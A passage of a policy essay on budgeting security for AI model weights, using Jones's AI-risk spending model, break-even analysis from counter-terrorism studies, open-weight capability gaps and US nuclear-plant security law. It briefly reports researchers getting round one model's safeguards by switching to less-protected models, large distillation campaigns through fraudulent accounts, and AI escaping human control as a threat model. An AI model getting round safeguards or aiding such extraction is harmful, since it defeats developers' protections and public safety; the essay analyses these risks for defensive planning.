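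US government agencies value each life saved at about $10 million when they decide whether safety rules are worth their cost. At that value, the deaths of all roughly 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, more than a hundred times the country's annual output. Because this figure is finite, it sets an upper limit on the possible losses.

The calculation relies on a value that people reveal when they choose safer cars or demand higher pay for dangerous jobs. In those cases the risks are small and the rest of society carries on, so the choices are weak evidence of what people would pay to stop everyone dying at once. The total also leaves out future generations and anything people value about civilisation beyond their own survival, which is why Weitzman expected the true figure to be higher.

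### Jones's estimate for AI

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, used the value of a statistical life to estimate a budget for society. He began with Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent and led the United States to give up about 4 per cent of its output. Many AI experts think the chance that AI kills everyone is higher than 0.3 per cent, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones did not rely on this comparison, because the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think that 4 per cent was the right amount.

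A more informative rough calculation values each life at $10 million. Removing a 1 per cent risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head (about $85,000). If the danger is ten years away, people could spread the payment over the decade, at about 12 per cent of output a year. They should pay at most this much, and only if the money would remove the whole risk.

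Jones's model tries to account for how well the spending works. A typical person divides income between consumption, which is enjoyable now, and protection, which makes it more likely that there will be a future. The best share to spend on protection, *s*, satisfies:

*s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life*

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when everyone spends 1 per cent more. Jones suggests an effectiveness of at least 0.01, a risk of 1 per cent and a value of life equal to 180 years of consumption. Multiplying these gives 1.8 per cent of output.

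For a more careful estimate, he assumed that without spending there is a 1 per cent chance of extinction in ten years, that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. In the model, the best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for ten years. The table shows how the result changes when one assumption changes at a time.

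| Assumption | Best spending per year, as a share of output | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| The initial risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk, not half | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes four fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
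| A life is worth $5 million, not $10 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. These results depend on the ranges Jones chose for the assumptions, so they do not show that there is a 1 in 3 chance that spending is pointless.

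These recommendations are hard to reconcile with the $10 million value of life. Spending 15.8 per cent of output for ten years would cost each person about $134,000 and cut the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000. Even removing the whole risk would justify spending at most 12 per cent a year. The likely reason for the discrepancy is that the model, at least in the March 2025 version of the paper, compares the cost of one year's spending with the benefit of ten years' spending.

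If the cost of all ten years counts, the baseline assumptions no longer justify any spending, because the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. Spending would be worthwhile only if spending a year's output removed more than 80 per cent of the removable risk, instead of half. The rough estimate of 1.8 per cent would cover the whole decade, so annual spending would be about 0.18 per cent, or roughly $50 billion for the United States.

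This makes the effectiveness of the spending even more important than Jones suggests, but it does not show that society should spend nothing. The first measures against a danger may work much better than his smooth curve implies. Spending 1 per cent of output for a single year would cost $850 per person and would be worthwhile if it removed just under a hundredth of the 1 per cent risk. Some security measures might easily achieve that, although nobody has measured whether they do.

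### Why society's figure does not set one developer's budget

Even a reliable figure for society would not tell a developer how much to spend on guarding its weights. Jones's 1 per cent covers every way that AI might kill everyone. Jones's August 2025 slides describe two main versions of the danger. In one, people use a model to design a lethal virus that spreads for weeks before anyone has symptoms. A stolen model could make this easier, but so could one released with weak safeguards. In the other, an AI system escapes human control, which might happen without any theft.

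The developer therefore needs to know how much of the risk comes from theft of its own weights. If theft from one company accounts for a hundredth of Jones's 1 per cent risk over ten years, the chance is 1 in 100,000 a year, and at $10 million a life the expected loss of American lives alone is $34 billion a year. If theft accounts for only a ten-thousandth of the risk, the expected loss is $340 million a year. The value of a statistical life helps to price the loss, but the budget still varies a hundredfold depending on a probability that nobody can measure.

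The money could also reduce the same risk in other ways. Faster vaccine production would help against an engineered virus whether its designers used a stolen model, a rival's model or none at all. Unlike a developer's security team, a government working from Jones's figure would compare such options, and it might decide that another billion dollars would do more good in vaccine factories than in data centres.

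Most of the benefit would also go to people outside the company. Jones ends with this problem and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. Such a tax would raise money for protection but would not ensure that any particular company guarded its weights well.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Jones's baseline counts only people alive today. Some philosophers argue that the main loss from extinction would be the many generations who never live. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Thornley argue that democracies should not base policy on this reasoning, because it would support reducing the risk even if the present generation had to make extreme sacrifices. They think that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more than governments do now.

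Counting future people also brings back the problem of losses without a limit. If the future could contain trillions of lives, even a one in a trillion chance of losing it might outweigh a large and certain loss today. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show that this kind of conclusion is hard to avoid.

In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that has a 99.9 per cent chance of working. The next offer is a hundred years, with the probability again only a tenth of a per cent lower, and so on. Each new ticket looks better than the last, but after 50,000 trades the person holds a ticket for an unimaginably long life, with less than one chance in 10²¹ that it works, and almost certainly dies that night.

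Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for comparing risky options must do one of three things:

- It may be reckless, and give up any certain benefit for a tiny enough chance of a large enough one.
- It may be timid, and sometimes refuse a very slightly lower chance of a benefit however much larger the benefit becomes.
- It may allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

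The same problem arises with losses. A reckless developer would accept any guaranteed loss to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently large catastrophe. Beckstead and Thomas add that, under reckless theories, even the smallest chance of an infinite reward is better than any guaranteed finite one. They also argue that someone who weighs theories by how likely each is to be true will act recklessly if they give a reckless theory any weight at all.

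A timid developer, by contrast, might refuse to exchange a 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction for a very slightly higher chance of a much smaller disaster. One way to be timid is to limit how bad any outcome can be, much as Pindyck's cap does. Beckstead and Thomas find such limits especially implausible for suffering, because another year of misery does not seem to matter less after many others. A limit based on the value of existing lives is easier to defend, since people can die only once, but it holds only if future generations are left out.

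Another response is to ignore any chance below some threshold, such as 1 in a million. This would simplify budgeting, but the result depends on how the developer divides up its decisions. A 1 in 20,000 annual chance of catastrophe is far above the threshold, but the chance on any single day is about 1 in 7 million, so a developer that reviewed its security daily would always ignore a risk that it would count in an annual review.

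These puzzles are most troubling at odds such as one in 10²¹. Most published worries about AI involve much larger probabilities, and people can take a 1 in 100 or even a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe seriously without an exotic theory. Drivers wear seat belts against much smaller risks on each trip. The dispute matters more for one security measure at one company, which might lower the chance of catastrophe by one in a billion. Whether that reduction is worth $10 million depends on whether the loss has a limit and what it is.

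### Precaution and its own risks

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed a rule that does not depend entirely on such calculations. He had long criticised the strongest form of the precautionary principle, which forbids an activity until someone proves it safe. Doing nothing can also cause harm, so the strong principle may forbid every option. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein defends a narrower principle for catastrophic harm. He argues that governments should pay something extra to avoid even unlikely catastrophes, as people do when they buy insurance. If nobody can estimate the probabilities, it may be reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case, provided the cost is not extreme.

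The extra payment is easy to apply when a developer has at least rough probabilities. With the packages in the Gordon–Loeb example, a developer that went by expected loss alone would choose the strict $5 billion package only if a theft would cost more than about $180 billion. If it gave catastrophic losses one and a half times their normal weight, that threshold would fall to about $120 billion. The developer still has to choose the weight, but it can announce it in advance and apply it consistently.

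The worst-case rule is less helpful for guarding weights because no security package makes theft impossible. The worst outcome under every package is that somebody steals the model, and the strict package also costs $5 billion. Applied mechanically, the rule would favour spending nothing. It makes more sense when an option removes the worst case altogether, such as deleting a dangerous model or never training it.

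Sunstein also insists on counting the dangers that precautions create. Weitzman similarly asked whether his theorem would stop all progress if people took it too literally, and noted that remedies for climate change, such as nuclear power and deliberate changes to the climate, might have fat tails too. Strict security could slow a developer's research into making models safe, or let a less careful rival build the most capable model first. If either could end in catastrophe, the principle supports both stricter and looser security, and the developer must again compare probabilities.

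However, some precautions carry more of this risk than others. Better locks, more testers and safer hardware mostly cost money, and a rich developer that overspends on them does little harm to anyone outside the company. Measures that stop researchers from studying a model, or halt a careful developer while others continue, could make a catastrophe more likely. A developer that cannot estimate the chance of catastrophe therefore has good reason to spend generously on locks, testers and hardware, and to ask for much better evidence before blocking research or halting its own work.

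## Counter-terrorism budgets and break-even analysis

A developer that wants better evidence before delaying its own research can use break-even analysis to decide how much is enough. The analysis calculates, from the cost of a protective measure, the lowest probability of harm at which the measure is worth paying for. This is called the break-even probability. The developer then only has to judge whether the true probability is above or below that figure, rather than estimate it.

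John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, and Mark Stewart, an Australian professor who studies the reliability of infrastructure, applied this method to American security spending after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), they asked how many terrorist attacks there would have to be for the extra spending to be worth its cost.

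### What $75 billion a year would have to prevent

Mueller and Stewart calculated that American governments were spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic security in 2009 than in 2001, after inflation. Federal homeland security programmes accounted for $50 billion of the increase, intelligence for $15 billion, and state and local governments for $10 billion. The total left out private companies' spending, the time passengers lose in airport queues, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Including any of these would have made the spending harder to justify.

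They defined the yearly benefit of a security measure as:

*probability of a successful attack × loss from the attack × share of risk removed*

A measure breaks even when this benefit equals its cost, so:

*break-even probability = cost / (loss × share of risk removed)*

If the answer is more than 1, it is a number of attacks per year.

Mueller and Stewart assumed that older security measures and a more watchful public had already halved the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45 per cent of the original risk, a figure they meant to be generous. For attacks that each cause $100 million of damage, the break-even number of attacks is $75 billion/($100 million × 0.45), or 1,667 a year. The table shows their results for other losses.

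| Loss from one attack | Example | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | a high estimate for a small attack | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | none given | 167 a year |
| $5 billion | the London bombings of 2005 | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | the attacks of September 2001 | about 1 a year |
| $1 trillion | a nuclear bomb at a port | 1 in 6 years |
| $5 trillion | a nuclear bomb in central New York | 1 in 30 years |

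Mueller and Stewart describe the 1,667 attacks as the number the spending would have to prevent. This is slightly misleading, because in their formula it is the number that would succeed without the protection. The new spending would stop 45 per cent of them, or 750, which at $100 million each would cost the same $75 billion.

*Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (2014) assumes that the new spending removed 50 per cent of the risk. To break even, the spending would have to stop 150 of 300 attacks a year, each as costly as the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. The actual toll was far lower. Islamist terrorists killed 19 people in the United States in the 12 years after September 2001.

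The result also holds under even more generous assumptions. If the new spending had removed all the risk, it would still have had to stop 750 small attacks a year, or 15 the size of the London bombings, to break even. A reader can accept that the spending was excessive without knowing the exact chance of an attack.

Break-even analysis sometimes supports security spending. Mueller and Stewart thought that stronger cockpit doors were probably worth their cost. In *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* (2014), they calculated that the Los Angeles police would justify their $1.3 billion budget by saving about 185 lives a year. They thought this was plausible in a city with about 300 murders and a similar number of road deaths each year.

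### Why the size of the loss still matters

Break-even analysis avoids estimating the probability of an attack, but it still needs a figure for the loss. Between the top and bottom rows of the table, the required number of attacks falls by a factor of 50,000 because the assumed loss rises by the same factor.

Even for one kind of attack, the estimated loss can change a lot. In 2011, Mueller and Stewart used $100 million for attacks like the failed 2010 Times Square car bombing. In 2014, they thought such a bomb might cause roughly $500 million of damage, about as much as the Boston bombing, which had shut businesses and kept visitors away. That change alone cuts the break-even number of attacks by four fifths.

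The nuclear cases matter most for AI because spending on them could be justified even if attacks were rare. Mueller and Stewart replied that anyone who thinks a nuclear attack is dangerously likely should spend money on preventing nuclear attacks, not on general protection. This is good advice for AI developers too. A developer whose main fear is that a stolen model will help someone make a biological weapon should concentrate on guarding the models that could provide that help. But it still has to judge whether the danger is likely enough to justify this narrower spending.

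### Probability neglect

Mueller and Stewart argue that American officials had avoided judging how likely attacks were. They use Cass Sunstein's term "probability neglect" for people's tendency to focus on how bad a very frightening outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is. When people do this, officials can justify nearly any expense by describing the worst case.

Their evidence came from Department of Homeland Security documents. After an extensive search, they found only one numerical estimate of how much a measure reduced risk. They found the likelihood of an attack described only in words such as "high" and "imminent".

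The department had also often given probability too little weight when ranking targets. It gave each target up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 for the likelihood of one, then added the scores. An important target that nobody would attack could score 80, while a minor one that somebody was certain to attack might score 50. Multiplying the scores would have given the first target zero.

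Mueller and Stewart asked why the department could not estimate probabilities when insurers did. In 2009 a typical premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541, which implies that insurers put the chance of an attack on it below 1 in 30,000 a year. However, the federal government was helping insurers to cover terrorism losses, which weakens the comparison.

The charge of probability neglect could fairly apply to anyone who demands a huge security budget by describing an engineered pandemic, without considering how likely a theft is to cause one. But officials have more reason to overspend than developers do. They are rarely proved wrong for supporting too much security, they get blamed for the next attack if they supported too little, and taxpayers pay for it. A developer pays for its own security but would bear little of the loss from a catastrophe, so it is more likely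 to neglect the size of that loss than to exaggerate it.

### Attackers who adapt and attacks that never happen

The formula treats the share of risk removed as fixed, but attackers can look for easier targets. Anthropic describes how researchers at Zhipu, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model by collecting its answers. When Fable's safeguards got in the way, the researchers switched to an older Anthropic model and a competitor's model, which they thought were less well protected.

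Thieves whom one developer keeps out could likewise turn to a less protected rival with an equally capable model. If half of them did, the break-even probability would double.

Adaptation can also hide the benefits of security. Some attackers may never try because they expect to fail, and a year without attacks looks the same whether the defences deterred people or nobody wanted to attack. Mueller and Stewart acknowledge that supporters of counter-terrorism spending could credit it with the low number of deaths, but they find this hard to believe. They estimate total spending against domestic terrorism at about $100 billion a year. At $14 million a life, that spending would have to prevent about 7,000 deaths a year to be justified by lives saved alone.

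They also thought that few of the 54 cases of Islamist terrorism that came to light in the United States in those 12 years could have caused $500 million of damage. Officials often hinted that they had secretly stopped larger plots, but when Dana Priest of the *Washington Post* asked for examples, even in general terms, they gave her none.

This is a good reply for terrorism, because the police usually publicise their successes. However, known plotters are by definition people whom security did not deter, so they reveal little about more capable people who gave up. The problem is worse for model weights. A foreign intelligence service that studies a developer's defences and decides not to attack makes no announcement, and there is nobody to arrest. The developer might then conclude that its defences were a waste of money, even though they had worked.

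### A break-even probability for a developer

A developer can use the same formula for the number it finds hardest to estimate, the chance that a theft leads to catastrophe. Suppose that extra protection costs $1 billion a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by 20 percentage points, from 30 to 10 per cent. Suppose also that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. All these figures are illustrative. The 20-point cut takes the place of the share of risk removed:

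*$1 billion / ($10 trillion × 0.20) = 0.0005*

The protection is worth its cost if a theft would have at least a 0.05 per cent chance, or 1 in 2,000, of leading to catastrophe. If the protection also delays the developer's research at a cost of $20 billion, the total cost is $21 billion and the break-even probability rises to 1.05 per cent, or about 1 in 95.

| Loss from a catastrophe | Break-even probability, no delay | With a $20 billion delay |
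|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 5% | never pays |
| $1 trillion | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| $10 trillion | 0.05% | 1.05% |
| $100 trillion | 0.005% | 0.105% |

If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and the protection caused no delay, a director who opposed the protection would have to be confident that fewer than 1 in 2,000 thefts would end in catastrophe. Two directors who put the chance at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20 could both vote for it without settling their disagreement. If the protection caused the delay, their votes would differ, and the company would have to return to the argument about how likely a theft is to end in catastrophe, which it had hoped to avoid.

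The board could also use the formula to calculate how much a measure must reduce the risk of theft. If it agreed on a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe after a theft, the $1 billion measure would have to lower the yearly chance of theft by at least 10 percentage points. No reduction would be large enough to justify spending $21 billion.

The calculation so far counts only the loss from catastrophe. In the imaginary theft described at the start, a replacement model, the lost commercial lead and ordinary misuse cost $5 billion altogether. Lowering the yearly chance of theft by 20 points would save an average of $1 billion a year, so protection that didn't delay research would pay for itself even if a catastrophe were impossible. If the protection did delay research, counting these ordinary losses would lower the break-even probability only from 1.05 to 1 per cent. The dispute about catastrophe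 therefore affects the decision in this example only if security slows research.

The result depends heavily on the 20-point cut in the chance of theft, which nobody can measure well. If the same measures lowered that chance by only 2 points, the break-even probabilities for catastrophe alone would be ten times higher, at 0.5 and 10.5 per cent. A developer that started with a 5 per cent chance of theft could cut it by at most 5 points.

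Testing each measure separately also helps. Mueller and Stewart cite a study of shopping centres in which reporting suspicious packages, the cheapest measure, reduced the risk by 60 per cent, while searching bags at the entrance reduced it by only 15 per cent. Suppose the first $100 million of the developer's $1 billion achieves 15 of the 20 percentage points. That spending breaks even if 1 theft in 15,000 leads to catastrophe. The remaining $900 million achieves only 5 points, so it breaks even only if about 1 theft in 560 does. A board that looked only at the total might approve the $900 million because the first $100 million was such good value.

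Mueller and Stewart's answer was persuasive because the number of attacks required was so far above the number on record. A developer has no record of catastrophes after thefts to compare with the 1.05 per cent. Break-even analysis is therefore most useful to a developer when protection is so cheap that almost any chance of catastrophe would justify it, or so expensive that hardly any would.

### What a thief could get without stealing

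The loss in the formula should include only harm that security would prevent, so it depends on what a thief could get without stealing the weights. A thief could instead use an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall published or stolen weights, and users can remove the safeguards from both.

The best open-weight models are now only months behind the best proprietary models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that they were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177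 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of the tasks that models can complete.

The gap may be a little wider for hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested skills that attackers use, such as finding software flaws and working through a simulated company network. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the leading open-weight models performed like the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different measure and found that the gap for GLM-5.3, a newer model, was at the upper end of AISI's four-to-seven-month range.

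These models can already do some of the harm that people fear from a stolen one. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, describes how GLM-5.3 built working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI. Someone who wanted that kind of help would have little reason to steal a similar model.

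Another alternative to theft is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had observed operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba conduct more than 151 million exchanges with its models between May and July. At its peak, the campaign collected nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train its Qwen models. It attributed another 23 million exchanges over the same months to Moonshot, which makes Kimi.

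Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and the number of exchanges does not measure how good the copies were. Distillation produces an imitation of the original model rather than the model itself, and it requires computers and engineers. It is therefore a realistic alternative to stealing weights for a large company or a state, but not for a small terrorist group unless someone publishes the resulting model. Still, the original model's safeguards do not carry over to the copy, and Anthropic's own research found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or hacking tasks even if the copied answers contained little about those subjects.

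The two alternatives are probably connected. Anthropic accuses the makers of Kimi and GLM, which are among the best open-weight models, of distilling its models. If developers got better at preventing distillation, open-weight models might fall further behind, and stealing weights would become more valuable. Nobody has shown how much of these models' ability came from distillation, so the size of this effect is unclear.

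### Older and unreleased models

To allow for these alternatives, a developer can add another factor to the formula, the share of the harm that would not happen without the theft:

*break-even probability = cost / (loss × cut in chance of theft × share of harm that depends on the theft)*

The table uses the earlier costs and a $10 trillion loss, with invented shares for three models.

| Model | Share of harm that depends on theft | Break-even probability, no delay | With a $20 billion delay |
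|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased, with no equivalent elsewhere | 100% | 0.05% | 1.05% |
| On sale for a few months | 25% | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Already matched by an open-weight model | 1% | 5% | never pays |

An older model is worth less protection because a thief gains little by stealing it. If an open-weight model can do the same things, the thief can download that one instead. Even before then, a company can collect the older model's answers while the model is on sale.

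Outsiders normally can't collect answers from an unreleased model to distill it. All the distillation campaigns Anthropic found between February and September 2026 targeted its generally available models. It saw no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public could not use. An unreleased model may also be much further ahead of open-weight models than the published gaps suggest. Raschka compares open-weight models only with proprietary ones that people can use, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a developer keeps a model private for six months, and open-weight models take another four to match it after release, a thief who steals it at the start gets a ten-month lead over open-weight models.

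Some older models still need strong protection, because a model can lag in most areas but remain the best at something dangerous. The published gaps can miss this because they are averages or cover only particular skills. AISI warns that its hacking results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, and that the results do not cover other abilities.

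A few months' delay can also be valuable in itself. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders could use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as capable. Four months may be enough to repair a lot of software, but probably not to build the vaccine factories needed against an engineered virus. The value of delaying a theft therefore depends on the type of danger as well as on how soon an open-weight model will catch up.

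A developer with a limited budget should therefore protect new models most strictly while they are still in training, and relax that protection only after open-weight models have matched their most dangerous abilities. A company may instead prioritize protecting its released model, because that model earns revenue while the unreleased one is still an expense.

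## Nuclear plants and the attack they must be able to stop

Break-even analysis needs a figure for the loss, and people dispute that figure for AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's commercial reactors, sets its main security requirement without pricing a meltdown or estimating the chance of an attack. It describes an attacking force in what it calls the design basis threat, and every plant must be able to keep that force from causing a large release of radiation.

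### How the requirement works

The design basis threat covers how many attackers a plant should expect, how well trained they are, and what weapons and tactics they use. The public version is vague. It describes several well-trained and dedicated people with weapons they can carry, helped by an insider who may take an active part. The exact numbers are secret. The fullest public account of how the NRC chooses them is *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

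The NRC requires plants to prepare for credible attacks, not the worst attack anyone can imagine. Its threat staff study what terrorists have done elsewhere, including the size of their cells, how often they have used a weapon, and whether they used it in a stable country or a war zone. The staff therefore make a rough judgement of likelihood, but they only have to decide whether an ability is credible enough to go on the list.

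Each plant's owner writes a security plan, gets the NRC's approval and hires private guards. Every three years, a professional team stages mock attacks, typically three over three days, using laser equipment instead of live weapons. The attackers try to reach a "target set", the smallest group of equipment whose destruction would release radiation. The guards only have to keep the attackers from disabling that equipment. They don't have to defeat the attackers, because that might take offensive tactics that private forces can't legally use.

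The exercises find faults. GAO's observers watched one site whose ability to defend itself was "at best questionable", and at another inspection the guards may have learned from a leak what to expect. Passing also doesn't prove that a plant can reliably stop an attack, since one with only a 37 per cent chance of stopping each mock attack would still stop all three about one time in twenty.

### Where cost may not count

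US law requires nuclear plants to provide "adequate protection" to the health and safety of the public. The leading case on how cost bears on this standard is *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit in 1987.

The case concerned backfits, changes that the NRC orders at plants it has already licensed. Under a 1985 rule, the NRC would order a backfit only if the change substantially increased protection and the benefit justified the cost. The NRC accepted that plants had to meet the existing standard of adequate protection whatever the cost, but it wanted to weigh costs when deciding whether to raise that standard. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, argued that the law never allowed the NRC to consider costs when ordering backfits.

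The court rejected both positions and divided protection into two tiers. The NRC may not consider cost when it sets or enforces the level of adequate protection. It may also order improvements beyond that level, and for those it may apply cost-benefit analysis as strictly as it chooses. One of the three judges agreed about the second tier but saw no need to discuss the first, which the two sides did not dispute. The NRC rewrote the backfit rule in 1988 to follow the ruling, and the courts upheld the new version.

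In support, the court cited a 1973 decision in which the NRC's predecessor reasoned that a plant is "no safer because it is needed". It also cited a 1961 Supreme Court case about a company that had started building a reactor before proving it would be safe to run. There, the regulator could not consider the money already spent. Under a similar law, an AI developer could not argue for weaker security by pointing to the billions it had just spent training the model.

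Suppose a new barrier would cost $50 million per plant and prevent an expected $10 million of harm. Every plant has to build it if the NRC decides that adequate protection requires it. Otherwise, the barrier fails the cost test and no plant has to build it. Which tier the NRC puts the barrier in therefore matters far more than the cost comparison, and the law gives little guidance on that choice. The 1987 ruling adds only that adequate protection does not mean zero risk. In 1989 the same court let the NRC define the term case by case instead of by a formula.

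The NRC has changed its view of how much security adequate protection requires. In 1994, after the first World Trade Center bombing and after an intruder drove into a nuclear plant, it added truck bombs to the threat that plants must defend against. It called this a prudent step beyond adequate protection and checked that the benefits justified the costs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the rule that followed the attacks of September 2001, instead redefined the security that adequate protection requires, so the NRC may not consider cost when it requires plants to defend against the revised threat.

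### How the threat changed after September 2001

The industry could not openly object to the cost of a measure needed for adequate protection, but it could invoke an exemption. Since 1967, plants have not had to defend themselves against an "enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or another person. The regulator made this rule with a possible Cuban attack on a Florida reactor in mind. A federal court upheld it in 1968, accepting that the whole nation shares the risk of such an attack and that the armed forces are the proper defence.

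In January 2003 the NRC's threat staff sent a tougher draft of the design basis threat to the industry, other federal agencies and state governments. The table shows what happened to the draft's main parts, according to GAO's reconstruction.

| Part of the threat | Industry's objection | Staff's final advice | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck bomb | so large a bomb was unlikely, and some sites lacked room for the barriers | cut to the size the industry proposed | accepted the advice |
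| Weapons | some cost too much to defend against, or were typical of an enemy state | dropped several | dropped two more |
| Violent insider | $2 million to $8 million per site, plus $5 million a year | kept | kept, but staff vetting could count as reducing the danger |

The staff had good evidence for including the two weapons that the commissioners removed. One had turned up in weapons caches in the United States, and the other was easy to get and appeared in terrorist training videos. The document summarising the decision contained no reason for removing them.

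GAO called the process generally logical but found that it made the changes appear to be based on what the industry considered reasonable and feasible to defend against. GAO did not establish that the industry's objections had caused the changes, which the NRC attributed to further study of the intelligence and of what plants could reasonably do. But the same staff had assessed the threat and collected the industry's comments at the same time, so an outsider could not tell which had led to the changes.

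The commissioners' own reason was that private guards cannot reasonably be expected to stop everything. GAO accepted that the commissioners could make such a judgement, but they had no written criteria for it and had not settled whether "reasonable" included cost. One commissioner told GAO that he had supported including a weapon because he thought the defence against it was affordable. Another could vote to leave a weapon out because the defence seemed too expensive, and cost would then influence a standard that is supposed to ignore it.

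The security costs were significant but not ruinous. The industry estimated that plants had spent over $1.2 billion on security since the attacks, or about $18 million for each of 65 sites. It also estimated that defending against one disputed weapon would cost each site $1 million to $7 million, plus up to $2 million a year. Over ten years that could reach $27 million, more than the average site had already spent on security.

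GAO recommended written criteria for the commissioners' decisions and a separate office to hear from the industry. The NRC resisted the criteria, saying they would reduce the commissioners' discretion. It accepted the second recommendation, and GAO later recorded that the threat staff would no longer collect the industry's views in the early stages of a revision.

### What private guards can reasonably be expected to stop

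In the 2007 rule, the commissioners made their reasoning explicit by limiting the threat to attackers "against which a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend", and they left out attacks from the air. Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued in court that this limit unlawfully reintroduced cost as a consideration. A local campaign group and the states of New York and California supported the challenge.

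The challengers lost in the Ninth Circuit's *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), where two of three judges found nothing in the record to show that the NRC had considered cost. The two judges thought "reasonable" referred to what was practical and to the proper division of work between companies and the state. Guards can fight people who arrive by truck or boat, but shooting down an airliner takes weapons that private companies are not allowed to own. The NRC could rely on other federal agencies to prevent an attack by airliner, and on measures inside the plants to limit the damage.

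The third judge accepted the standard but dissented over its application to aircraft. The NRC had said that its own studies showed a low likelihood of a harmful release. The judge pointed out that the studies in the court record contradicted this and that, according to one, even a small plane could damage a reactor's core.

The majority only had to decide whether the NRC had acted arbitrarily, not whether it was right. Its reasoning is convincing for anti-aircraft weapons, since a power company could not legally fire them however much it spent. The reasoning is weaker for the number of attackers a plant must be able to stop. The judges suggested that a plant might have practical trouble housing a private army, but the main obstacle to a larger guard force is its cost.

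The NRC also applies the exemption for enemies of the state based on whether guards could be expected to stop that kind of attack, regardless of the attackers' nationality or who sent them. In 1994 and 2007, the industry claimed that the exemption covered the new threats, and the NRC rejected the claim both times.

Cost has recently become a more open consideration again. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), proposed in June under an order from President Trump, would replace many detailed rules with broader goals. The NRC expects it to save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, or roughly $50 million a year. Some of the savings would come from less drug testing and paperwork rather than fewer guards. In *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*, the commission's chairman, Ho K. Nieh,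 said that the old rules reflected the threats and technologies of the past.

Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues in the group's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the changes are simply meant to save owners money. As the group reads them, guards would no longer have to prevent some attacks that could release more radiation than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and owners could rely on local police instead of their own armed force. The NRC maintains that protection would remain adequate. Both sides can use the same legal standard because it forbids the NRC from trading protection for money but lets the NRC decide how much protection is adequate.

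### The British rule of gross disproportion

British safety law openly takes cost into account but gives it less weight than risk. An employer must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when the side of a roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal explained that this means an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The employer must prove that the cost is grossly disproportionate.

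Suppose that a reactor has 40 years left to run and a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that would cost £100 billion. A new cooling system would halve that chance. Ignoring discounting, it would prevent an expected loss of:

*1/200,000 × 40 × £100 billion = £20 million*

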